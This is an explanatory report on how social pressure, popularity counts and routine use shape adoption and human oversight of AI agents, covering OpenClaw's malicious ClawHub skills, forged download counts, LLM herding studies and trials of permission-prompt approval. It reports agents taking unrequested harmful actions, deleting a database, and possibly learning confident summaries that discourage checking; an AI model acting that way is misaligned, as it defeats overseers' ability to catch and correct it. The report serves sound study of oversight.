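Employees may feel pressure to use AI even when their company says that usage doesn't count. Amazon told its staff that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several said they worried that managers were watching it anyway, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools (Financial Times interviews, cited in Fortune, 2026). Such pressure could also explain part of the link between managers' and engineers' use of Copilot CLI at Microsoft.

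Some companies have since changed course. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Amazon had scrapped its usage leaderboard, and Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' AI use. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* reports that under Amazon's new guidelines, usage is not the goal. These changes could help researchers measure how much of employees' AI use depended on pressure. Removing a leaderboard is a better test than imposing a cap, because a cap reduces use whatever people's motives are.

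### Competition between companies

A company may also copy a rival that it believes is making a mistake. Suppose two companies each decide whether to stop approving their agents' actions. Doing so saves $5,000 a month in staff time but adds $8,000 a month in expected accident costs. If only one company does it, that company works faster and earns an extra $2,000 from new customers, while the slower company loses $6,000 from customers who leave. Each company's monthly result, compared with both keeping approvals, would be:

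| | Rival keeps approvals | Rival drops approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps approvals | $0 | −$6,000 |
| Company drops approvals | −$1,000 | −$3,000 |

Neither company would gain by dropping approvals first. But if one does, perhaps because it underestimates the risk, the other should follow. Both then lose $3,000 a month, and neither can restore approvals alone without losing more, even if both know the agent's exact error rate.

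The figures are invented, and the reports from Meta and Amazon describe rivalry and pressure among employees, not between companies. The reports are also about how much people use AI, not how closely they supervise it. Rivalry would reduce supervision only where people can get ahead by checking less, as they could on Meta's leaderboard.

### Matching remedies to motives

Researchers could tell the motives apart by changing one condition at a time and watching whether people still follow others. The remedies in the table are based on how each motive works, and most still need testing.

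| Motive | Sign that it is the main cause | Remedy that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from others | People follow well-informed peers more than uninformed ones | Publish test results and failures |
| Avoiding regret or blame | People follow the majority more closely when they will find out how their choice turned out | Agree beforehand who is responsible, and don't punish reasonable caution |
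| Seeking approval | Behaviour changes when colleagues can see it, even with nothing at stake | Have respected colleagues openly support careful checking |
| Protecting a reputation | Managers copy more when their employers can see their choices | Judge decisions on the evidence available at the time and the cost of failure |
| Keeping up with competitors | Companies follow direct rivals but not equally informed companies in other markets | Set rules that bind all the rivals |
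| Obeying an employer | Use rises when a target begins and falls when it ends | Replace usage targets with measures of checked, useful work |

Better evidence is the natural remedy when people follow others to learn from them. When a manager follows others to protect a reputation, the evidence probably also has to reach the people who judge the manager. Refusing to follow Accounts is still risky for the head of Billing if nobody else knows about a bad trial, but it looks sensible if the whole company knows. Even that may not be enough. Almog told one group of workers that the specialist knew about their strong records, but they still relied on the AI less than workers whose reliance was private.

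An employee who earns a bonus for using more tokens will still earn it after seeing evidence about the agent's error rate, so the employer has to change what it rewards.

Some remedies also conflict. Hiding who uses an agent would protect people from their colleagues' disapproval, but it would make it harder for colleagues to learn from each other. A company could avoid some of this conflict by publishing each department's total use, review rates and errors without naming anyone.

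## Do popularity counts and online talk replace checking?

People who choose an agent from the internet are usually copying strangers and can't ask them what they tested. They may see only that a project has 83,000 stars or 4,000 downloads, or watch a video of an agent doing something impressive. The counts would be good evidence if each click recorded an independent trial. But in the basic cascade model, a thousand adoptions can reflect just two trials, and an online count may reflect none, because many of the clicks weren't judgements about reliability.

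### What the numbers record

GitHub users star a project to show appreciation or to bookmark it. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which stars correlated only moderately with use. Downloads are a closer measure of use, but *How are AI agents used?* (2026) points out that they count installations. Adding a tool to a coding agent on a new virtual machine, a temporary computer simulated in software, counts as a download. A company that starts a hundred such machines a day could add a hundred downloads daily without anyone making a new decision to use the tool.

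A viral demonstration shows that an agent can do something, but not how often it fails. If an agent completes a task one time in five and a thousand people each try it once, about 200 will be able to post a genuine video of it succeeding. Someone who watches 20 of those videos will see no failures, even though about 800 attempts failed.

Popularity counts can also be out of date, because a project keeps its stars after it changes. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, surveyed the public registry of MCP servers, which are programs that connect agents to outside tools such as databases and calendars. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51% had changed their description, software packages or network address between versions, and 370 had moved to a different host under the same name.

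Kraishan also scanned the code of 14,353 servers for security weaknesses. Servers with nearly three times as many stars had only 22% lower odds of a serious warning, after allowing for factors such as age and amount of code. Only 56% of the warnings that Kraishan checked by hand were real, so the scanner's errors may have hidden a stronger link.

At best, popularity counts are evidence about the decision to start using an agent. Like adoption rates, they don't show how closely people supervise it.

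### Songs and download charts

In the best-known experiment on popularity counts, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let people listen to and download 48 songs they didn't know. They divided most participants among eight separate "worlds", each showing how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Another group saw no counts, so its choices measured each song's own appeal. With counts visible, the most popular songs pulled further ahead of the rest, and different songs succeeded in different worlds.

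The effect was stronger in a second experiment, which listed songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them on a grid. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* and found that the earliest choices predicted a song's later popularity better than the song's appeal did, but only when songs were ranked by downloads. A high count can persuade people that something is good, and ranking by that count also means they see it first.

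The crowds partly corrected themselves. Hashemi and colleagues used van de Rijt's 2022 method to compare the first and second halves of each world's downloads. In 15 of 16 worlds, the later downloads matched the songs' appeal more closely. But people can tell within minutes whether they like a song, whereas an agent's faults can stay hidden, so there is less reason to expect crowds choosing agents to correct themselves.

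Duan, Gu and Whinston (2009) found signs of herding in downloads of free software from CNET. Downloads of a program rose or fell sharply when its place in the download ranking changed. User reviews helped less popular programs but made no difference to the most popular one. Popularity therefore came close to replacing other people's assessments, although the researchers couldn't observe whether anyone tested a program after downloading it.

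### OpenClaw

In early 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw, first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, became popular far faster than anyone could examine it. The programmer Peter Steinberger built the free assistant as a hobby project. It runs continuously on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot Moltbot* reported that it had 83,000 GitHub stars, and *ClawdPwned* later put the figure at over 141,000. Steinberger wrote that the project was less than three months old and unfinished, and that "most non-techies should not install this".

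The assistant often had root access, meaning full control of the computer. According to ClawdPwned, users connected it to their Slack workspaces, personal data, financial accounts and social media. These reports don't show how much access a typical user gave or how many users approved each action, so they are better evidence of rapid adoption than of reduced supervision.

Users could extend OpenClaw with "skills", files of instructions for new tasks. *Agent Skills* (2026) reports that one marketplace for skills grew from 2,179 to 40,285 listings in the 20 days to 5 February, while OpenClaw's stars were also surging. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that ClawHub, OpenClaw's own registry, nearly doubled from 33,399 to 65,175 listings in the 91 days to late June.

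Criminals used the registry too. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a campaign that the company Koi Security disclosed on 1 February. By 5 February, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills stole saved passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data. One account's skills had almost 7,000 downloads and were among the most downloaded on ClawHub, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills target OpenClaw users*. The attackers also inflated their download figures, so this number doesn't show how many victims there were.

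ClawHub responded by screening skills automatically, but between February and May, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. ClawHub deleted them after Unit 42 reported them.

ClawHub's users showed little sign of checking skills for one another. In June, 78% of listings had neither a star nor a comment. Xiong and Zhang also searched the skills' text for signs of sensitive capabilities, such as running commands or reading passwords, and found at least one in 85% of the skills they could read. This measure exaggerates the danger, since a web address in the text was enough to count as network access, but it does show how many skills would have been worth checking.

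Downloads were a poor guide even to whether a skill would stay on ClawHub. In the March data, skills that stayed tended to have fewer downloads than those that disappeared, but in June they tended to have more. After Xiong and Zhang adjusted for age, more downloads were again associated with a lower chance of staying. Trusting skills with many downloads could therefore have looked sensible or foolish, depending on the month and the method.

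Automated scanners couldn't reliably identify the skills that needed attention either. The three that ClawHub used disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they all assessed. Two reviewers examined a sample of 180 skills by hand, and the best scanner caught about 61% of those the reviewers thought needed attention.

### Forged popularity

Attackers can fake a popularity count much more easily than they can build a good product. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, demonstrated this with a harmless skill that imitated a backdoor. He inflated its download count to over 4,000, which took it to the top of the chart, and developers in seven countries installed it before he ended the test.

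O'Reilly told The Stack that users take popularity as a sign of safety. His test is consistent with that, but he had no identical skill with an honest count for comparison. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes how ClawHub placed skills with more downloads higher in its search results, so some people may have installed the skill simply because it was easy to find. The music experiments separated these two effects by showing counts with and without a ranked list, and a similar test could separate them for skills.

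Fake stars are common on GitHub. Hao He and colleagues searched its public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred one project and then went quiet, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects at about the same time. They found six million suspected fake stars and 18,617 projects that had apparently run campaigns to collect them. At the peak in July 2024, about one in six projects that gained at least 50 stars that month had run such a campaign. The method can wrongly flag honest projects, but GitHub had deleted 90% of the suspected projects, compared with 5% of a random sample of other projects.

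Most of the deleted projects probably spread malware disguised as pirated programs, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools. Of the surviving projects that the researchers examined, 17% were AI projects, the largest category after spam and phishing.

The fake stars do not seem to have attracted much genuine interest. A 1% rise in a project's fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month, compared with 0.36% for the same rise in real stars. After two months, the association with fake stars turned slightly negative. Buying stars therefore looks like a poor way to build a lasting reputation, but an attacker who wants a few quick victims doesn't need one, and 84% of the suspected projects were active for less than ten days.

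### Do people ask for evidence in popular discussions?

Online discussion could make up for misleading counts if readers challenged popular claims. In *When Visibility Outpaces Verification*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) studied this in 865 threads posted to the Reddit forums r/openclaw and r/moltbook between 1 January and 6 February 2026. The second forum shares its name with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that drew wide attention at the time. Discussion on r/moltbook was more speculative, while r/openclaw dealt more with installing and repairing the software.

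The researchers searched the comments for signs that people were asking for or offering evidence, such as a link or the words "source" and "proof". They compared the most popular quarter of threads in each forum with the rest.

| | r/moltbook, popular | r/moltbook, other | r/openclaw, popular | r/openclaw, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threads with a request for or offer of evidence | 33.0% | 16.1% | 54.2% | 35.1% |
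| Median delay before the first one, where there was one | 4.21 hours | 0.34 hours | 0.00 hours | 0.00 hours |

On r/moltbook, evidence clearly took longer to appear in popular threads than in less popular ones, and some popular r/openclaw threads also had long delays. In both forums, evidence was more often absent from the less popular threads, even though the study's abstract describes evidence in popular threads as "significantly delayed or entirely absent" by comparison.

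Even the delay is less worrying than it looks, because the medians leave out threads where nobody mentioned evidence at all. Combining the published figures gives the share of all r/moltbook threads in which someone had asked for or offered evidence by a given time:

| Time since the post | Popular threads | Other threads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9% | 12% |
| 6 hours | 19% | 14% |
| 24 hours | 27% | 15% |

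The difference at one hour is small enough to be chance, and by six hours the popular threads were ahead. A quiet thread may get all its comments in the first hour, so any request for evidence has to come early. A popular thread can get its first such request as late as the next day, which lengthens the median delay. So the pattern could arise even if popularity made no one less inclined to check.

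Shi and DiFranzo set a low cut-off for "popular" threads, a score of 5.25 on r/moltbook and 3 on r/openclaw, where the score is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. They recorded the scores at the end of the study, so early commenters may have seen lower ones. Good evidence may also have attracted votes. They say explicitly that their study does not show that visibility causes less scrutiny.

Their word search is also a loose measure of checking. It would count any link, whether or not the link supported a claim, and the phrase "open source", which is likely to be common in a forum about open-source software. On r/openclaw, at least half of the first matches came within about 18 seconds of the post. Few people could have read a post and found evidence in that time, so some matches may have been automatic replies or links that the poster added.

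Shi and DiFranzo propose an experiment that could separate these explanations by showing people the same claim about an agent with a high or low score, and with evidence appearing early, late or never. The experiment would need to record whether people then test the agent, since someone can ask forum members for a source and install the software anyway.

### When the crowd includes AI

An agent looking for a skill for its user can read the same popularity counts that a person can. Researchers have begun to test whether language models, the AI systems that such agents run on, follow crowds more than people do. In most of these experiments, the models described as "agents" only answer questions and don't use tools to carry out tasks.

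*The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (Hitz, Feng and colleagues, 2025) repeated two surveys of about 280 people each, using GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash in place of the participants. The surveys offered choices between hypothetical messaging apps or energy policies, listing each option's features and the share of the participant's friends who had adopted or endorsed it. The models also received each participant's age, education and other characteristics. Compared with people, the models tended to need fewer friends to have adopted something before they would adopt it too. For energy policies, friends' support accounted for 51% of the influence on GPT-3.5's choices and 32% on Gemini's, compared with 13% for people.

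The researchers then simulated how an app would spread through social networks after a random 1% of members adopted it. When GPT-3.5 replaced 20% of the people, the app reached 2.2 times as many members. For energy policies, the increase was only 14%.

Research at the US Federal Reserve appears to contradict this. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a trading experiment with four language models in place of the original 32 finance professionals. Each trader could buy or sell an asset worth either 0 or 100, had a private signal that was right 70% of the time, and could see earlier trades. The models traded regardless of their own signal in 0% to 9% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 12% to 19% for the professionals.

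All of the models' cascades went against the crowd, which suggests that they often ignored the information in earlier trades rather than understanding it better. In one round, a run of sales had pushed the price down to 15.52. A model with a bad signal bought anyway, reasoning that a 30% chance of 100 made the asset worth 30. But the price already reflected earlier bad news, and combining that news with the model's own signal made the asset worth only about 7.

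The different tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Hansen and Lee gave the models a signal of known accuracy and a clear goal, so the models could calculate an answer without considering anyone else. The choice between messaging apps had no right answer and no trial result, so friends' behaviour was one of the few things the models could use. In most of the trading experiments, the price also moved with the crowd, which reduced the benefit of following it. The moving price can't be the whole explanation, because when the price was fixed, the models still followed their own signals in over 99% of decisions, even though following the crowd would have paid in about 38% of them.

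The models also followed others much more often if Hansen and Lee told them whenever doing so was the best choice. A company could therefore make its agents more or less inclined to follow a crowd by changing a few sentences in their instructions.

Hashemi and colleagues ran a version of the music experiment with 13 newer models, which read song lyrics and decided what to recommend. As with the messaging apps, there was no right answer. Seeing popularity counts shifted the models' recommendations away from their independent choices, on average several times more than it had shifted people's choices. People's downloads had later moved back towards the songs' appeal, but the models' recommendations didn't reliably do so. More capable models followed the counts less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the songs were listed in order of popularity. The comparison with people is rough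 because they had listened to different songs and downloaded them, rather than reading lyrics and making recommendations.

How much models follow others' choices also depends on how they learn about them. In *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), models herded less, and in some cases not at all, when they discussed a question with one another instead of reading a summary of how many had chosen each answer. A download count is much more like that summary than like a discussion.

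An agent choosing a skill usually has a description and a popularity count, but no trial result of known accuracy. This is closer to the song experiment than to the trading one, so the agent may well follow the count. If it installs the skill, the count rises, and the next agent sees a slightly more popular skill although no person has made a decision. But an agent can also read all of a skill's instructions in seconds, which few people would bother to do. If its user has told it to check for suspicious instructions first, a crowd of agents might examine skills more thoroughly than a crowd of people. Nobody seems to have tested which of these happens on a real registry. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) finds the same gap in financial markets, with mixed evidence on whether language models herd and no test of which behaviour dominates in live trading.

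## Does routine use weaken human checking of agents?

Most people who install an agent then have to supervise it. Claude Code's original default settings, for instance, required users to approve every file the agent wrote and every command it ran, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Usage logs, surveys and a large trial now show fairly clearly how people handle such requests.

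### Approving almost everything

When Anthropic announced auto mode as the new default for Claude Code, it reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, about half of active terminal users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. About 62% had used bypass mode or told the agent to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

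A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, someone who reads every one will approve 97% of them. A user may also reject a plan only because they prefer a different approach.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as connecting to outside services or reading files that contain secrets. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Careful code review can't make up for approving actions without close review, because a deleted file or a leaked password may leave no trace in the code.

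In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Among the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a much smaller study, 13 of 16 people said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. Human review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. Because the collection contains only failures, it can't show how often automatic approval ends badly.

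### What happens when a prompt is dangerous

To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic ran a trial with 1,053 paid testers hired by a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what, and they worked in an environment built for the trial. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The agent never ran the dangerous command, so approving it did no harm. Auto mode's automated check judged the same commands.

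The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, and the automated check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to complete the comparison:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed only what the automated check let through, they would have stopped 6 more commands out of 116, raising the total caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

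People refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check stayed equally accurate throughout. Tiredness could explain that decline, but it can't easily explain why people missed about 83% of dangerous commands early on.

The trial may understate how carefully people check commands at work. Testers had no code of their own to lose, and an engineer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic's announcement doesn't report how many safe commands the automated check blocked in the trial, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. It also doesn't state whether the dangerous command's position was randomized. If it wasn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts when it appeared may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

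People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these oversteps.

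The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differed. More than a third of the requests in Yan's experiment were unwanted, while Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan's participants also read plain descriptions instead of computer commands, and spent about eight seconds on each. Some of the actions they approved were hardly mistakes, such as an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% allowed. So people can refuse an agent's requests when the requests are few, easy to understand and often objectionable, but a coding agent's prompts usually meet none of those conditions.

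### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does from when it starts until it next stops.

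Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, arguing that these users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubles with experience, but the extra interruptions affect only about one turn in 25.

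Interruptions are also an imprecise measure of oversight. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Interrupting prevents harm only if the user notices in time, and Cursor deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025 and found that they rarely watched agents at work. In Wu and colleagues' more recent survey, 57% said they watched and intervened when necessary.

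Individual users may also have changed less than the comparison suggests. It covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study in February had averaged nearly five a day. These heavy users might have wanted to delegate from the start. Anthropic also says some of the increase may come from people adjusting the original default to suit themselves.

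### Fatigue, automation bias and loss of skill

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. They blame the design of agents as well as long use. An agent's user has to pursue a goal, follow the agent's plan and foresee the effects of each action while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it.

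Several processes could weaken the user's checking at different speeds. Approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after answering many prompts, can set in within an hour. Automation bias can start with the agent's first request, because that request is already a finished recommendation. This might partly explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly at the start of their sessions.

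Loss of skill takes much longer. The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. As Mitchell and colleagues explain it, the more a machine does, the less its operator practises the work and the less they know about what is going on. But the operator has to take over when the machine fails, which tends to happen in the rarest and hardest cases. For example, an engineer who has let an agent manage a database for a year may have to spot a subtly wrong command.

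Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews contain signs of this. One developer said that even changing a font size took "quite a bit of time" because they hadn't written the code. Others avoided the problem by continuing to check closely. One read and approved every line of serious work, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes that nobody would depend on.

The evidence that routine use does lasting damage to human checking is still weak. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of people who wrote essays with AI, reports from developers who find supervision numbing, and research on older kinds of automation. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which students with coding agents completed more of their initial tasks but understood the code less well. None of this work follows the same people over months of supervising agents to see whether they catch fewer errors. Anthropic's trial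 measured a decline within single sessions, and people may recover from it overnight.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agents could learn to write confident summaries that discourage checking. Users would then approve more readily, and their approvals would look like evidence that the agents had improved.

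One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but not to rule it out. Interruptions increase with experience, which suggests that at least some users are adapting.

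### How much of the decline is social?

People could check agents less because they are tired of prompts, the agent has worked well for them, a product's default changed, they are short of time, or their colleagues check less. Researchers have some evidence on the first four causes but hardly any on the last.

Only fatigue has experimental support, since the testers performed worse as a session went on. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 34% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests became familiar. This may be habit more than exhaustion, in which case rest wouldn't restore the person's attention.

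Personal experience of success is almost as well documented. In the same survey, 32% said they oversee an agent less once it has proved reliable. That can be sensible if the successes were on similar tasks and the person would have noticed a failure. The gradual increase in automatic approval among Claude Code's users fits this explanation, but people also see more prompts as they gain experience, so fatigue would produce much the same increase.

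Default settings can change how closely people supervise agents, even when their opinion of the agents stays the same. Dhanorkar and colleagues quote a developer who used the default mode and had "not messed around with the configurations". Garner Health used central settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. A change like that could remove more approvals in a day than fatigue does in months. Employees may also reasonably take the company's choice as a recommendation.

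Time pressure is harder to measure because it comes and goes. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees recalled having three hours to deliver some work and deciding "I'm not going to read anything". In the survey, 42% said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The question combined all three reasons, so the figure can't be broken down by reason.

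No known study measures whether colleagues' approval habits change a person's own. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much freedom they give agents, while differences between kinds of task explained 2%. Some of the variation between developers could come from their teams' habits, but it could equally come from temperament or the kind of software they work on.

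The same survey offers weak evidence of social pressure. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were also more likely to say that others' productivity with agents made them doubt their own way of working. The correlation was moderate (0.37) and links two feelings, so it doesn't show that anyone approved more actions as a result.

People can learn how others supervise their agents. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that when he asked two Anthropic staff members how the company runs Claude Code safely, he heard that "almost every single person uses auto mode". Readers might follow that example, which could be reasonable because Anthropic's staff have seen far more of auto mode than most people. Salerno and colleagues cite research showing that developers commonly copy one another's instruction files for agents and leave the limits on the agent's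 behaviour largely unchanged. A developer could therefore adopt someone else's rules without deciding how much supervision the agent needs.

The trial shows that people can check agents poorly without colleagues to copy. Its reported design gave testers none, yet they approved 86% of the dangerous commands. They may have brought habits picked up from others, but fatigue, automation bias and low stakes could produce a result that bad on their own. If peers matter, they probably worsen an existing problem.

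A company could measure how much colleagues' example contributes to weaker checking. It could plant harmless test commands, as Anthropic did, in the sessions of engineers who approve actions manually. It could then pick half of the teams at random and switch everyone else in those teams to auto mode. If the engineers who still had prompts in those teams started catching fewer test commands than those in the other teams, with the same agent and similar workloads, their colleagues' example would be the most likely explanation.

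### When nothing goes wrong

Success and copying can also reinforce each other. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and described what she called the normalisation of deviance, in which people repeatedly break a safety rule, nothing terrible happens, and the organisation comes to regard the practice as normal.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Challenger case. Engineers had documented erosion of the rubber seals in the shuttle's rocket boosters, but the organisation treated each safe return as further proof that the damage was acceptable. At first, engineers had to show that a flight was safe. As the launch schedule slipped, the burden of proof gradually shifted to anyone who wanted a delay, who had to show that the flight was unsafe. On the night before the launch, engineers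 warned that the seals could fail in the cold, and managers overruled them. The managers sincerely believed that the shuttle was safe, so this was not a deliberate gamble.

Barkett and colleagues apply the idea to the companies that build AI. They identify four conditions that encourage such drift: pressure to deliver, false reassurance from past success, divisions of labour that keep warnings from the people who could act on them, and outside overseers who become too close to those they oversee. They find all four in AI development, where companies may treat each release that causes no catastrophe as support for the next. Because they chose their historical cases from well-documented disasters, the cases show how drift happens but not how often it leads to disaster.

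Their paper doesn't discuss users who approve an agent's actions, but the idea applies to them fairly easily. Suppose the booking team has a rule that someone must read every command. One engineer approves a few unread before a deadline, and nothing breaks. Others do the same, and by the autumn nobody reads routine commands. A new engineer who joins then will learn the job by watching colleagues click "approve". Those colleagues relaxed because of their own experience with the agent, but the new engineer has none and is copying them. The logs will still show a person approving every command, so the team will appear to be following the rule.

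A clean record is weak evidence that an agent is safe. A perfectly safe agent is about 2.7 times as likely to complete 300 sessions without a serious accident as one that causes such an accident once in 300 sessions on average. Barkett and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. It is a mistake, though, to count the same record again each time another person relaxes because of it.

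Knowing about accidents doesn't seem to be enough to keep people checking agents closely. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. Knowing about problems is unlikely to make people careless, so developers who delegate more may hear about more problems in ways the survey didn't capture. But one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

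### Can fewer approvals mean better oversight?

If people approve nearly every prompt, removing many of them may reduce safety only slightly. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that prompts fell by 84% when Claude Code could act freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits the damage it can do. A session with 60 prompts would have about ten. The user might stay as alert as the testers were early in their sessions, but those testers still caught only 17% of dangerous commands. Fewer prompts would therefore help mainly if the sandbox contained the mistakes that people missed.

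People could also shift their attention to decisions they judge better, such as whether to approve a plan. Users' willingness to reject plans suggests that they engage more with plans than with single commands. However, agents sometimes depart from their plans, and Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers often treated a plan as a faithful account of what the agent went on to do. A user can therefore approve a sound plan and never see a harmful command that the agent adds later.

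Handing approval to a better check has the most evidence behind it. At the rates in Anthropic's trial, auto mode would let more dangerous commands through than manual approval only if the agent attempted nearly eight times as many. If people caught 60% of them, as they did in Yan's experiment, the agent would still have to attempt almost four times as many. Users could conceivably cause such an increase by giving the agent much longer and riskier jobs because they no longer had to watch it.

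Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes and the sample included only flagged sessions, so the check may not account for the entire difference. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the trial.

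The outcome also depends on what the check does when it finds a problem. In another version of Yan's experiment, an automated check let harmless actions through and referred the rest to the participant. It flagged all seven unwanted actions, but people approved 46% of them, so the result was no better than when they reviewed everything. Auto mode avoids some of this by blocking the action and letting the agent look for a safer way. Cursor, whose coding agent has a similar feature, reports that its check blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that only about 7% of chats include an interruption.

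People still review the hardest cases. Claude Code goes back to manual approval after its automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A user who has let the automated check handle everything else will have had little recent practice at reviewing actions, which is the situation Bainbridge described.

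## How could copying lead people to hand over control too early?

Suppose an engineer sees the booking team using a coding agent and tries it too. It does well on a few small jobs, so she lets it run more commands without asking. She now sees less of what it does and notices fewer of its mistakes, so it seems to be improving. She recommends it to a friend on a third team, who copies her settings. Both now run the agent with broad permissions, and neither has good evidence that this is safe.

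Each step in this chain is plausible, but the whole chain could still be rare. If six independent steps each had an 80% chance of happening, all six would happen only about a quarter of the time. The evidence is also much better for some steps than for others.

| Step | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues visibly use an agent, so others try it | Judek's forecasting experiment and Microsoft's staff records | Moderate |
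| People who use an agent come to give it broad permissions | Experienced users of Claude Code approve more automatically, but they may have differed from the start | Weak |
| People who give broad permissions check less | They see fewer prompts, but experienced users also interrupt more often | Strong for approvals, mixed for other checks |
| People who check less notice fewer failures | This is close to arithmetic, but nobody has measured the size of the effect over months of use | Strong for direction, unknown for size |
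| People who notice few failures think the agent is reliable | In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 32% supervised an agent less once it had proved reliable | Moderate |
| An agent that seems reliable attracts more users | Accuracy information affects adoption in experiments, but nobody has followed the effect of hidden failures | Weak |

People can start using an agent without giving it broad permissions. Most respondents to Stack Overflow's April 2026 survey rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot.

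Someone could also skip the middle of the chain by copying a colleague's permissions on the first day, as the engineer's friend did. This would be the most direct way for social proof to lead people to hand over control too early, and shared settings files make it easy. But this step has the least evidence, because nobody seems to have tested it.

People can check agents' work less simply because there is so much of it, regardless of what their colleagues do. At OpenAI, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day watching them would have only about ten minutes for each hour of agent work.

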